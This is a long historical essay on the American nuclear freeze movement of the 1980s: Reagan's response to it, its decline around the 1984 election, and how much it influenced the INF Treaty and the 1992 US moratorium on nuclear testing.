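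The historians Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson emphasise Reagan's long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. In 1945 he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them, and his diary entry on the film shows that he felt the danger personally. That November NATO also rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. It could help explain the January speech, but not the softer addresses of July and October, which came before the exercise. The diary is also ambiguous evidence, because Reagan responded to the film, which depressed him, by planning a defence of his existing policy. His biographer Lou Cannon thought him "content to be a performer rather than a policymaker" in nuclear diplomacy. If Cannon was right,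 Reagan's private feelings are a poor guide to what the government did.

Reagan's defenders offer a third explanation, that he always meant to rearm first and negotiate afterwards. In May 1982, before he had any reversal to explain, he told reporters that rebuilding American defences would help prod the Soviet Union into negotiating cuts, according to The Michigan Daily's *Reagan pushes arms reduction in TV address* (1982). That early statement supports the explanation, but almost anything he did would fit it, because harsh words could count as rearmament and gentle ones as negotiation. By January 1984 the House had released money for the MX and the first Euromissiles had arrived, but rearmament was still far from complete. The MX, which Zakheim says Reagan had to deploy before he could get Soviet cuts, was still in testing.

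Reagan hated nuclear weapons and believed in negotiating from strength before the freeze movement began. Those views can explain what he wanted, but not why he began to address the protesters in April 1982. The movement is the best explanation for that, because his aides were discussing it in writing that same week. The case that it influenced his January 1984 speech is weaker, because other events could also explain the speech. *The Day After*, NATO's Able Archer exercise and the arrival of the first new American missiles in Europe all came in the ten or so weeks before it, and an election year was beginning.

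## When and why did the movement fade?

Historians date the freeze movement's decline anywhere from 1982 to 1987. *The Other Eighties*, a history of the decade's activism, places its start after the midterm elections of November 1982. Peterson thinks the movement "lost potency" before Reagan's campaign for re-election. The Italian historian Santese, who worked through the freeze campaign's minutes and correspondence, puts the main loss of supporters and money after Reagan's re-election in November 1984 (*Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo*, 2014).

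The dates differ partly because the movement did not peak all at once. Its largest rally came in June 1982 and its House vote in May 1983, and public concern about nuclear war peaked around December 1983. The movement had the most money and election volunteers in the autumn of 1984. Its activity and political pressure eventually declined, but public support for a freeze held up throughout. Support averaged 72% in 1982 and 1983, and 78% of respondents favoured a mutual, verifiable freeze in a 1984 Gallup poll that Santese cites.

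### A freeze with consequences

According to Wittner, Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan in 1980 that ran until 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then the general public, and finally take the issue into elections. By the summer of 1983 it was roughly on schedule, but the Senate had not accepted a freeze and the House had released money for the MX missile.

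That December more than 500 delegates attended the Freeze Campaign's annual conference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. They decided to stop asking Congress for a resolution and instead demand that it cut off money for testing and deploying nuclear weapons, which activists called the "quick freeze". It covered only activities that each side could check without inspections, so it left out production, the hardest part of the original demand to verify. Unlike the House resolution, it would have bound the United States, because the Pentagon cannot test or deploy a weapon without money.

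Many activists disliked the change. They thought a ban on production was verifiable too, and pointed out that the Call had included one. Early in 1984 some Massachusetts delegates, led by Sommaripa, who had helped write the original plan, refused to work for the quick freeze and kept lobbying for a complete one. The national committee feared that two rival bills would confuse supporters and waste effort. It could hardly ignore Massachusetts, where the movement had begun and where every senator and representative backed a freeze.

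The quick freeze attracted so few sponsors in Congress that the leadership gave up on a vote in 1984. A year earlier, 278 House members had voted for the freeze resolution, but at least 82 of them had also voted for the MX missile and could not easily sponsor a bill to stop its testing. In the autumn, against the campaign's wishes, Kennedy offered the Senate his old non-binding resolution of 1982. It lost by 55 to 42. Kennedy had won about 40 votes in 1983, so support in the Senate had barely changed.

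In June 1984 Randy Kehler, the Freeze Campaign's national coordinator, published an appeal for the antinuclear organisations to speak with a common voice. Only SANE responded favourably. Other groups thought the campaign was too narrowly focused and had become too involved in elections.

Some of the campaign's own members also wanted a broader demand. The delegates who narrowed the proposal for Congress in December also called for a worldwide freeze and the withdrawal of all nuclear missiles from foreign territory, hoping to move closer to the European movements. The campaign was now asking Congress for less than the Call had proposed, while its international demands went further.

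### The missiles arrive and the talks stop

By then, the European campaign against new American missiles needed help. By Santese's figures, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague in October 1983, 500,000 each in Rome and Bonn, and 400,000 in London. The first of the missiles still arrived the next month. On 23 November, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles, and in December they refused to set a date for resuming the START talks on strategic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin new arms talks until March 1985.

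The missile deployment was a serious setback for the freeze. The movement had wanted to stop the missiles before they were in place, and a simple halt would now leave them there. A mutual freeze also required Soviet agreement, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks. Reagan's supporters could blame Moscow for the walkout, though the movement blamed Reagan.

Once the missiles arrived, the protesters no longer had a deadline to organise around, but many Europeans still opposed the deployment. In United States Information Agency polls, opposition fell in Britain and Italy between December 1983 and May 1984, but rose from 50% to 59% in Belgium and from 56% to 59% in West Germany.

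### Seven candidates for a freeze

The last stage of the 1980 plan was an election. According to The Peace Calendar, a newspaper for peace activists, American law requires any group that raises or spends more than $1,000 to elect or defeat a federal candidate to register as a political action committee (PAC). Freeze supporters therefore set up Freeze Voter '84 in June 1983, legally separate from the Freeze Campaign. It aimed to elect a president who supported a freeze, win a pro-freeze majority in the Senate and enlarge the existing one in the House. Forsberg chaired its board, which in November 1983 hired Bill Curry, who had run for the House as a Democrat in 1982, as executive director.

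Freeze Voter wanted to endorse a presidential candidate during the Democratic primaries. Other peace PACs were more cautious and compared the candidates' records before deciding on an endorsement. Seven of the eight Democrats in the race said they supported a freeze, which made the choice harder. The table is based on Santese's account of the candidates' positions.

| Candidate | Position | Activists' reservations |
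|---|---|---|
| Alan Cranston | Halt American testing and deployment while negotiating a full freeze | Had voted for the B-1 bomber |
| George McGovern | One-year unilateral moratorium; cut the Pentagon budget by 25% | Little chance of winning |
| Jesse Jackson | Freeze, military cuts and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | Had made antisemitic remarks |
| Gary Hart | Freeze; backed the quick freeze by April | Had also supported build-down |
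| Walter Mondale | Freeze; suspend underground nuclear tests and some deployments | Would not promise a full freeze within 100 days |
| John Glenn | Freeze | Had also backed the Jackson-Warner resolution |
| Ernest Hollings | Freeze | Had also backed the Jackson-Warner resolution |
| Reubin Askew | Opposed | – |

Forsberg publicly named Cranston, McGovern and Jackson as the best candidates for the movement. Another board member, Bob Chlopak, objected that nobody should comment until the board had agreed, and the board then required a two-thirds majority for any endorsement. Curry favoured Mondale. Many local supporters were moving to Hart, which worried board members who thought his commitment to the freeze was weak.

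In February 1984 the board tried using the quick freeze as a test for candidates. Hart, Mondale and Jackson all said they supported it, which was easy because the bill was not going to reach a vote, so the test could not separate them.

By June only Hart and Mondale had a realistic chance of the nomination. Forsberg saw no important difference between them on the freeze. Curry argued that an early endorsement of Mondale would give the movement more influence, but the board postponed its decision until after the party's convention. Pam Solo, who sat on Freeze Voter's executive committee, later judged that the organisation had been politically unprepared. It never had a freeze candidate of its own, and its divisions kept it from giving any candidate much help in the primaries.

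Freeze Voter did better with the party itself. More than 150 of its activists were delegates to the Democratic convention that July, according to *Freeze Voter Records*, the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's guide to the committee's papers. The party's platform promised that on 20 January 1985 a Democratic president would challenge the Soviet Union to stop the arms race. If the Soviets did the same, the United States would temporarily stop testing nuclear weapons underground, testing anti-satellite and space weapons, and deploying new long-range missiles. Negotiators would then work on a full freeze that included production. Curry called it the toughest position on arms control that a major party had taken since the atomic age began. Delegates rejected Jackson's proposals for deeper military cuts and a no-first-use pledge.

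### Mondale's campaign

Freeze Voter endorsed Mondale after the convention and told supporters to vote on 6 November to end the arms race. It concentrated on Pennsylvania, Ohio, New Jersey and New York, where it thought Reagan was vulnerable. By early September its volunteers were canvassing door to door and by telephone in 250 cities and building lists of freeze supporters. Some worked full time for several months in a "Freeze Corps". The organisation was still settling legal questions three months before the vote, and on 6 August the Federal Election Commission answered its query about what its affiliates could spend independently on candidates (*AO 1984-30*, 1984).

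Morale was already falling in September 1984. Chip Reynolds, a Freeze Voter official who had come from the Freeze Campaign, told the board that full-time volunteers wanted to win with Mondale but could see that his campaign was going badly. That made it harder to recruit and keep people. Many activists gave up on the presidential race and worked for House and Senate candidates instead. Mike Rubin, who ran Freeze Voter in New Jersey, complained that Mondale had not made the arms race the focus of his campaign and that reporters were more interested in abortion, the deficit and the economy.

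Rubin's complaint about Mondale is only partly fair. On 9 September Mondale ran a television advertisement, *Table* (Museum of the Moving Image, 1984), attacking Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader while the arms race went on. A second, *Arms Control 5* (Museum of the Moving Image, 1984), contrasted Reagan with the presidents who had signed arms agreements. In October, The Texas Observer (1984) printed a speech in which Mondale said the election was "about specifics, like the nuclear freeze".

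Mondale's larger problem was that he also wanted to look strong. In the foreign policy debate in Kansas City on 21 October, he defended the freeze and agreed to give up the MX and the B-1. But he said he supported the Pershing, cruise and Trident programmes and would develop the small Midgetman missile and the Stealth bomber. A full freeze would have stopped most of these programmes, so activists who had never trusted him had a new reason to doubt him.

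Reagan won 49 states and about 59% of the popular vote. Curry had called the election the final referendum on the freeze, but the result does not measure support for it. In the 1984 Gallup poll, 78% of people favoured a freeze. If voters held the same views, at least 37% of them favoured a freeze and voted for Reagan, which would be more than three-fifths of his voters.

Freeze candidates for Congress did better than Mondale on the same day. Four of the eight Senate candidates and 25 of the 35 House candidates whom Freeze Voter targeted for support won, according to the Swarthmore guide. Some, such as Senator Carl Levin of Michigan, were incumbents who might have won without help. But the results don't suggest that voters punished candidates for supporting a freeze.

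### Twenty staff, then one

Freeze Voter grew and shrank quickly, according to figures from the Swarthmore College Peace Collection and, for September 1984, from Santese.

| Date | Freeze Voter's size |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | No budget, office or staff |
| November 1983 | First executive director |
| September 1984 | 40 PACs in 32 states; more than 20,000 volunteers; $1.84 million raised by the affiliates |
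| November 1984 | 20 full-time national staff; nearly $3.5 million raised in all |
| After the election | One full-time employee |
| 1987 | Falling donations |
| February 1989 | Dissolved |

The drop from twenty staff to one exaggerates the movement's collapse, because most election committees lay people off after polling day. The following years are better evidence of its decline. Freeze Voter planned to build a permanent network, train organisers and elect a pro-freeze Senate in 1986, but it struggled to fund its training institute. By 1987 Reynolds, now its director, acknowledged that the movement had lost some momentum. The arms race was "no longer burning its way into the public conscience", in the guide's words, and freeze groups were spending much of their time on internal problems. So many peace groups were asking for money that donors were confused.

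In 1985 Freeze Voter and the Freeze Campaign discussed a merger because the public saw them as competitors for money and volunteers. Lawyers told them that the Freeze Campaign could raise money only from its members, and that Freeze Voter would lose much of its network and donor base in a merger. In December 1987 the Freeze Campaign instead merged with SANE, the one organisation that had welcomed Kehler's appeal in 1984. Freeze Voter continued until its remaining staff announced that they would leave after the 1988 elections. Its board then gave the assets of its training and education arms to another arms-control group.

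The merger came three years after the organisation began to shrink and was partly a way of keeping some of the network alive, so it is a poor date for the movement's decline. Santese objects that most histories stop in 1984, missing how long the campaign remained active in politics.

### Did the public change its mind?

Several explanations assume that Americans turned against the freeze or lost interest in it as a policy. Maar argues that support began to wane after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, while the administration kept repeating that a freeze would preserve the "balance of terror". If he is right, support should have been lower in 1984 than before. The 78% in Gallup's poll suggests that it was not, although differences in how pollsters worded their questions could hide a small fall. The shootdown may still have made supporters less eager to campaign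 for an agreement with Moscow.

Peterson concludes that in 1984 Americans chose "peace through strength" and SDI over the movement's less dramatic plan. Reagan did win, but more than a third of the electorate probably wanted both him and a freeze. Those voters had not rejected the proposal. They chose a president for other reasons, as Reagan's supporters in western Massachusetts had in 1980. Support for a freeze also did not fall after Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, which makes Peterson's claim less convincing.

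Another argument is that the freeze became obsolete once cuts were on offer. The Republicans made this case in their 1984 platform, which promised substantial reductions instead of a freeze at a dangerous level. But Reagan had been offering cuts since May 1982, and the freeze had its greatest success in referendums and in the House after that. In 1984 there were no talks at which to negotiate cuts. The argument fits the period from 1985 better, when negotiations resumed, and especially December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that removed the Euromissiles. It helps to explain why the movement did not revive, but not why it began to decline.

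### Did Reagan remove the fear?

A subtler explanation is Meyer's idea that concern falls once governments seem able to manage a problem. Organisers need a simple demand, which becomes less urgent when a government seems to respond. He notes that the freeze movement declined as Reagan moderated his language, although military spending was still rising and NATO was installing new missiles.

The share of people who named war as the country's main problem did not fall quickly after Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984, as it should have if the speech had calmed them. In a New York Times/CBS poll published nine days later, 20% named the risk of war and 19% named unemployment. Half the respondents were uneasy about Reagan's approach to foreign policy, and 45% were confident in it. That poll may have come too soon to measure the speech's effect, but in June 1985, 17 months after the speech, 23% of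 Gallup's respondents still named war or international unrest.

People in Britain heard the same speeches, but the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament still had more than 100,000 members in 1985, so Reagan's softer tone was not enough to empty an antinuclear movement. British activists, however, had American missiles on their own soil, a grievance that his words could not remove.

Meyer's argument fits politicians better than it fits the public. He holds that mass movements on nuclear weapons usually grow when some experts and officials are losing an argument inside the government and turn to the public for help. Once the government starts listening to them, they need the public less. Reagan gave moderates in Congress a reason to work with him when he adopted build-down in 1983, months before the movement's volunteers began to leave.

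Reagan's new tone also made him a less useful opponent for the movement and for the Democrats, who had planned to campaign against his belligerence. According to Santese, the movement thought he was trying to take the nuclear issue from it and win over parts of its coalition, and it had to change its strategy again. This more modest claim has better evidence than the claim that he removed the fear of war.

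### Did reporters and supporters move on?

Wittner describes a "rapid falloff" in news coverage after 1983. It came after the House vote and *The Day After* but before the movement lost money and volunteers at the end of 1984, so it could have contributed to the decline. Meyer observes that novelty helps protesters get coverage but wears off quickly, and by 1984 a petition or a resolution for a freeze was no longer new. Rubin's complaint in autumn 1984 supports the same explanation.

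Reporters may have lost interest because the movement gave them less to report. The quick freeze never reached a vote, and Freeze Voter spent half the year arguing in private about whom to endorse. The movement had grown without national coverage in 1981, but losing that coverage in 1984 probably hurt more because Freeze Voter was trying to influence a national election rather than town meetings.

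The House vote may also have hurt the movement by making people think the work was finished. Committed activists kept going, founding Freeze Voter five weeks after the vote and recruiting more than 20,000 volunteers. But the campaign had collected 2.3 million signatures in 1982, and some signers may well have assumed that the House had settled the matter. The low salience of nuclear war that July is consistent with this, but the economy could explain it just as well.

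### Did the Democrats absorb the demand?

Maar attributes much of the movement's decline to its success in Washington. He argues that politicians used its language to win votes, then diluted its resolution and voted for the MX missile. In his view, the movement lost its message by trying to appeal to everyone and by tying itself to these politicians.

The events of 1984 fit this explanation well. Seven Democratic candidates endorsed a freeze, three of them passed a test meant to separate them, and the nominee promised both a freeze and a list of new weapons. At the start of the year, supporters could tell which politicians wanted a freeze. By July, nearly every Democrat running for president had endorsed one, so activists could no longer learn much from an endorsement.

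The movement also became more partisan. In 1982 its ballot measures had let Republicans vote for a freeze without voting against Reagan. In 1984 it told the same people that getting a freeze meant defeating him. Most of its supporters who had voted for Reagan evidently preferred to keep him. They probably did not all leave the movement at once, but after the election they had little reason to give it money or time.

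It is hard to say what else the campaign could have done. Reagan opposed a freeze, Republicans controlled the Senate, and Congress had refused to sponsor even a partial freeze with legal force. If the campaign had stayed neutral, it would have remained open to Republicans but had no way to remove the officials who blocked it. The more cautious peace PACs, which compared candidates' records before endorsing anyone, avoided some of the quarrels but had no more success against Reagan.

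### Did the coalition break up?

Coalitions explain both the movement's rise and its decline, according to the main argument of a volume edited by the political scientists Thomas Rochon and David Meyer, as described by Lynne Rienner Publishers (1997). The freeze brought together people with quite different goals. One local organiser, interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, liked that he could discuss it with a neighbour and hoped it would lead to getting rid of nuclear weapons. Others wanted only to stabilise the balance between the superpowers. An activist jailed for protests at a weapons laboratory recalled in Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) that the Freeze Campaign seemed wary of direct action.

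The coalition's members could work together while the only question was whether to have a freeze. Once they moved on to legislation and candidates, they had to choose between priorities, and their disputes came in quick succession between December 1983 and June 1984. This timing supports the view that divisions in the coalition contributed to the movement's decline.

But the movement also had serious quarrels at its height. In California in 1982, the campaign for the ballot measure spent about $2 million on advertising, and its main financier, Harold Willens, made decisions in Los Angeles that he expected activists in the north to follow. One activist complained that the money had not built a local network that could produce a hundred letters to Congress at short notice. The measure passed anyway. Meyer notes that groups can manage their rivalries while a movement is growing, and that rivalry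 gets worse when money is scarce. The quarrels of 1984 are probably better explained by the lack of a next step that everyone could accept than by scarcity, since Freeze Voter was still collecting large sums that October.

Peterson blames the movement's loose structure, which had no clear chain of command. That structure worked well in 1982, when a town could organise its own vote without permission, but it was a handicap in 1984, when the national committee needed Massachusetts to support one bill. Hiring professionals was not a guaranteed solution either. Kleidman (1994) studied volunteers in several campaign organisations and found that in each one, paid staff sometimes helped volunteers and sometimes replaced or discouraged them.

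### Had it already lost before the election?

The International Disarmament Institute says that internal problems and Reagan's re-election slowed the campaign. Peterson challenges the second explanation, claiming that the movement had already lost its force before the election. But most of his evidence comes from White House files of 1982, and his account ends in March 1983, two months before the House passed its resolution and before Freeze Voter existed. His documents can show that officials had found a better answer to the movement by then, but not that the movement was weaker a year later.

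Santese's minutes are better evidence for 1984, and they support a limited version of Peterson's claim. By early that year the movement could not persuade Congress to sponsor a binding freeze, its top priority by then, so it had lost much of its power to change weapons policy before Reagan's campaign was fully under way. But the Democrats put a freeze in their platform that summer, and the movement was still attracting volunteers and money in the autumn.

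The 1984 election then caused most of the damage to the organisation. The founders' plan ended with that election, and activists had put their money and hopes into winning it. When they lost, they had no later stage to move on to. Mondale was so far behind that some of the discouragement came before the vote, but that was also an effect of the election.

E. P. Thompson, the British historian and antinuclear campaigner whom Maar quotes, thought that most social movements last about six years. The freeze fits this pattern, depending on the start and end dates chosen, but the pattern does not explain why movements end. Exhaustion is a plausible cause after four years of petitions, ballots and lobbying, but it is hard to distinguish from discouragement, because people who think they are losing tire sooner.

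### What the dates cannot settle

Between November 1983 and November 1984, new US missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviets left the arms talks, Reagan changed his tone, reporters lost interest, the quick freeze failed and Mondale lost. A movement might survive any one of these. The order of events makes some explanations unlikely, especially those that depend on the public having rejected a freeze, but it does not show how much each of the others contributed to the decline.

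The hardest question is how much the scale of Mondale's defeat mattered. A narrow loss might have left Freeze Voter with more donors and a claim to have moved votes, as its results in Congress suggested it could. Or supporters might have drifted away anyway in 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev began to negotiate. Monthly figures for donations and active local groups would help. A decline that began in the spring of 1984 would point to the failed bill and the loss of coverage, while a sudden drop in November would point to the election.

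## Did the freeze movement change nuclear policy?

In December 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles. The movement was short of money and public attention just as the United States and the Soviet Union began to make cuts that went further than a freeze. The two governments never signed a freeze, and historians still disagree about whether the movement deserves any credit for the cuts.

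### What the two governments did

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | American and Soviet negotiators resume talks in Geneva | No cuts yet |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | No agreement |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces | The United States gives up 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 |
| July 1991 | START I | Each side may keep 6,000 long-range warheads, down from just over 10,000 by the treaty's counting rules |
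| October 1992 | US law on nuclear testing | A nine-month halt, which later presidents extended |

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in November 1985, in Geneva. Two months later Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons, and at Reykjavik the two leaders came close to agreeing on it. In *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, published in The Korea Times, the abolition campaigner Danny Hall blames their failure largely on Reagan's refusal to accept limits on SDI, his missile defence programme. Some of Reagan's allies had wanted missile defence as an answer to the freeze, and it blocked a far more radical agreement than a freeze.

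In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle the question of intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI, which made the INF Treaty possible. START I followed after Reagan left office and required each country to cut its long-range warheads by about two-fifths. Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute in 2025, puts the START reductions at about 80%, but that figure is closer to the fall in the two countries' total arsenals over the following decades.

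Only the halt to nuclear testing closely matches part of Forsberg's demand. Wittner claims that by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, so the campaign had achieved its objectives. This is too generous, because the US Navy went on deploying new Trident II missiles through the 1990s, and the Soviet Union stopped building weapons partly because it dissolved.

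### The case for influence

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who joined the freeze protests as a student, concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest can push governments into talks but has little effect on the details of what they negotiate. Reagan's administration had wanted to finish a large modernisation programme before it entered new talks. Knopf argues that pressure from the freeze movement led it to start talks with the Soviets earlier than planned and hurry to prepare its own proposals.

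On this view, the movement got the government to "do something" about nuclear war, but not what the movement asked for. Knopf contrasts this with the 1950s protests against radioactive fallout. Eisenhower had preferred other arms-control ideas, but the protests led his administration to prioritize a halt to testing.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested the general claim statistically. He found that protest was a significant factor in when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, even after he allowed for other factors. The result makes it harder to dismiss the Reagan years as a coincidence. But there were few presidents and few rounds of talks to compare, and an alarming period can produce both protesters and a president who wants to negotiate.

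Knopf's dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, describes four ways activists can affect policy. They can create electoral pressure, break up a consensus among experts or in Congress, give officials ideas to use in internal arguments, and influence what foreign governments say in public. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* provides the most detailed evidence that activists affected policy in several of these ways under Reagan. It relies heavily on memoirs and on interviews with Reagan's former officials.

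The electoral evidence comes from Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan. He recalled that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" in 1984, and that the campaign thought Mondale was within reach of Reagan that summer. In September, after Mondale had attacked Reagan for never meeting a Soviet leader, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan had privately told Shultz that if arms control "remains an issue", perhaps he should propose to Andropov that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

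In Congress, the MX missile mattered more than the freeze resolution. Congress eventually funded only 50 of the 200 missiles the Pentagon had originally planned. Shultz later said this failure to deploy land-based missiles was a strong reason to pursue START, because the Soviet Union was well ahead in them. McFarlane recalled that the administration needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get its weapons funded. Cortright credits much of the cut to the Campaign to Stop the MX, a separate lobbying effort that ran alongside the Freeze Campaign. The two campaigns shared many supporters, but the freeze does not deserve all the credit.

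America's allies probably had the greatest influence on the INF talks. In May 1981 Chancellor Schmidt visited Washington and urged Reagan to negotiate, as Wittner recounts for the History News Network. That November Reagan proposed the zero option, which he later wrote "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night of the announcement Richard Burt, an American official, joked to the British activist Mary Kaldor that "we got the idea from your banners". West Germany's government later told Shultz that it needed a real negotiation and "not just a show". The Dutch government put off its decision on deployment until 1985.

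Wittner argues that the protests then influenced Gorbachev. According to notes from a Politburo meeting in February 1987, he told his colleagues that separating the missiles from SDI would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He was speaking in private, so this is better evidence than his later public tributes to antiwar groups. Reagan could hardly refuse, because the United States had been offering to remove the missiles since 1981. Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher disliked the result, having accepted the zero option in the hope that the Soviets never would.

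### The case against

White House staff spent more than a year answering the freeze movement, so George H. W. Bush was wrong, taken literally, when he said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." He credited "peace through strength" for the treaties, as some historians do. His argument is stronger as the claim that the administration listened, refused a freeze, and got more by refusing.

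The INF Treaty is the best example of a policy the freeze movement may have changed. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that activists and leaders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons moved the superpowers from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. Griffith (2025), in a review of the book, replies that she exaggerates the activists' influence on arms control. Reagan ignored the movement's call to halt deployment and put hundreds of missiles in Western Europe, which American negotiators then traded for the Soviet ones. He also got unprecedented on-site inspections, which he had been calling for since 1978.

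Griffith's argument about bargaining chips is strong. A freeze in 1982 would have left the United States with no missiles in Europe to trade for the SS-20s. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it is hard to imagine it doing so if NATO had deployed none. His claim that the administration "never wavered" from the zero option is less convincing, because in March 1983 Shultz persuaded Reagan to offer equal deployments instead.

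But the bargaining argument does not rule out influence by protesters. The missiles help to explain why Gorbachev wanted a deal, and the European protests help to explain why Reagan had proposed the zero option. This is weaker evidence for the influence of the American movement, mainly because the pressure came from Bonn and The Hague. Reagan also proposed the zero option before the freeze had attracted much national attention in the United States.

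Some critics give the credit to Gorbachev and Soviet weakness. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests within five months of taking power and proposed a world without nuclear weapons five months after that. This speed suggests he already wanted to end the arms race, and a struggling economy gave him a reason to. Former Soviet leaders deny that American military power frightened them into it, though they would have reason to deny it even if it were true. Gorbachev might well have sought large cuts without any Western protests. But he still needed an American president willing to sign, and Reagan's officials could have refused more easily if nobody at home or in Europe had been demanding a deal.

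The movement had even less influence on the content of START. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and Bush administrations built the treaty around a new idea of strategic stability that supported American military primacy. Freeze activists had wanted to end the competition in counterforce weapons, which these administrations wanted to win. This is consistent with Knopf's finding that protest has little influence once negotiators are working out the details.

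Left-wing critics make a different complaint. Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed for the freeze in Rhode Island, wrote in CounterPunch that the movement "made no demands on power". He remembered a worker from Electric Boat, which built nuclear submarines, happily signing his petition "because it meant absolutely nothing". The story fits the vote in Colorado, where voters were much less willing to support converting a local weapons plant. Lisnoff is right that signing required no sacrifice, which helps explain why the Senate could reject a freeze that most Americans supported.

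The claim that Reagan ignored the freeze "as if it didn't exist" goes too far. McFarlane recalled telling officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies that they and their deputies must each make at least four public appearances within thirty days. That much effort suggests the administration did not consider the movement harmless.

### From the test site to the statute book

The movement's clearest link to a change in the law is on nuclear testing. In December 1983 the Freeze Campaign adopted the "quick freeze" and asked Congress to stop paying for tests, though Cortright dates the idea to the campaign's 1985 conference. In August 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet testing on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Freeze Campaign and SANE responded with a petition for both countries to halt testing, which collected more than a million signatures in three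 months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In 1986 activists founded American Peace Test, which organised mass protests and civil disobedience at the Nevada test site.

Reagan kept testing, and the next push to end testing came from the Soviet Union. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded an antinuclear movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet military carried out most of its tests. The movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the site later closed. According to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019), the Soviet military moved its testing to the Arctic but carried out only one more test, in October 1990, and Gorbachev announced a new moratorium a year later. Boris Yeltsin continued it and asked the United States to do the same. France also stopped testing, according to Thomas Graham's *The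 CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021).

In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. The League's *Nuclear Testing Ban* summarises the plan that the Senate approved 68 to 26 in August. Testing would stop for nine months. For a little over three years after that, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, for safety and reliability only. From October 1996 it could carry out none unless a former Soviet state tested first.

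The amendment's lead sponsor was Mark Hatfield, the Republican who had introduced the Senate freeze resolution with Kennedy ten years earlier. Another sponsor was Carl Levin, whom Freeze Voter had backed in 1984. Their text, printed in the Congressional Record, barred the government from funding any test that did not meet its conditions. This applied the method of the quick freeze to testing alone. The sponsors attached the amendment to a $22 billion spending bill for energy and water projects, which made it harder to veto. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, called the plan "irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush signed the final bill on 2 October 1992.

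The 1992 moratorium on US nuclear testing took its demand, its method and two of its sponsors from the freeze years, so it is more closely connected to the movement than the INF Treaty is. But the Senate had rejected Kennedy's freeze in 1984, and the movement had shrunk since then. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia could not afford to test, and its president was asking for a halt. Activists had kept a specific proposal alive in Congress for nearly a decade, and it was ready when politics changed.

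The halt has also lasted, and the United States never carried out any of the 15 permitted tests. President Clinton signed a worldwide test-ban treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it by 51 to 48 three years later, according to the Arms Control Association, but the American moratorium continued. Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, notes that only North Korea has tested since 1998. President Trump called for testing to resume in October 2025. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported on an underground explosion in Nevada that used only conventional explosives.

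### Putting numbers on it

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate how much protest contributed to several cases in which governments or companies held back a technology. He estimates that the freeze movement contributed 20 to 40% to Reagan's change of policy in the 1980s and 5 to 15% to the treaties that followed.

Each figure is the event's probability with the protests minus its probability without them, not the protests' share of the credit. If Reagan had an 80% chance of changing course with the protests and a 50% chance without them, their effect would be 30 percentage points. Harrison first defined the figure as 100% minus the chance without protests, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen.

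The two estimates are consistent if protest affected the treaties only through Reagan. Suppose protest made Reagan's change 30 percentage points more likely, and his change made the treaties about 33 points more likely. Multiplying these, protest made the treaties about 10 points more likely, which is the middle of Harrison's second range. But Wittner describes pressure that also went through allied governments and Gorbachev. If he is right, the second range may be too low. If Gorbachev would have reached the treaties with any president, it is too high.

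Harrison based both ranges on his own judgment after reading about each case for two to four hours, rather than calculating them from data. He says that he is unsure of his reading and that he has taken part in AI protests. No one can rerun the 1980s without the freeze, so even a much longer study would have to rely on judgment.

Harrison's account of this case also has problems. He describes the first event as Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze", but Reagan never made such a move. He also says Reagan accused protesters of being Soviet dupes and then told them "I'm with you". Reagan said this in April 1982 and made his main accusations against the American movement that autumn, so the change was less steady than Harrison assumes in his estimate. Because Harrison looked for cases in which someone held back a technology, his figures cannot be used to estimate how often protest succeeds.

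I think the evidence is strongest for the movement's effect on the timing of talks and on Reagan's language in 1982, where the documents and the dates are consistent. Harrison's lower range for the treaties also seems reasonable.

### Losing the demand

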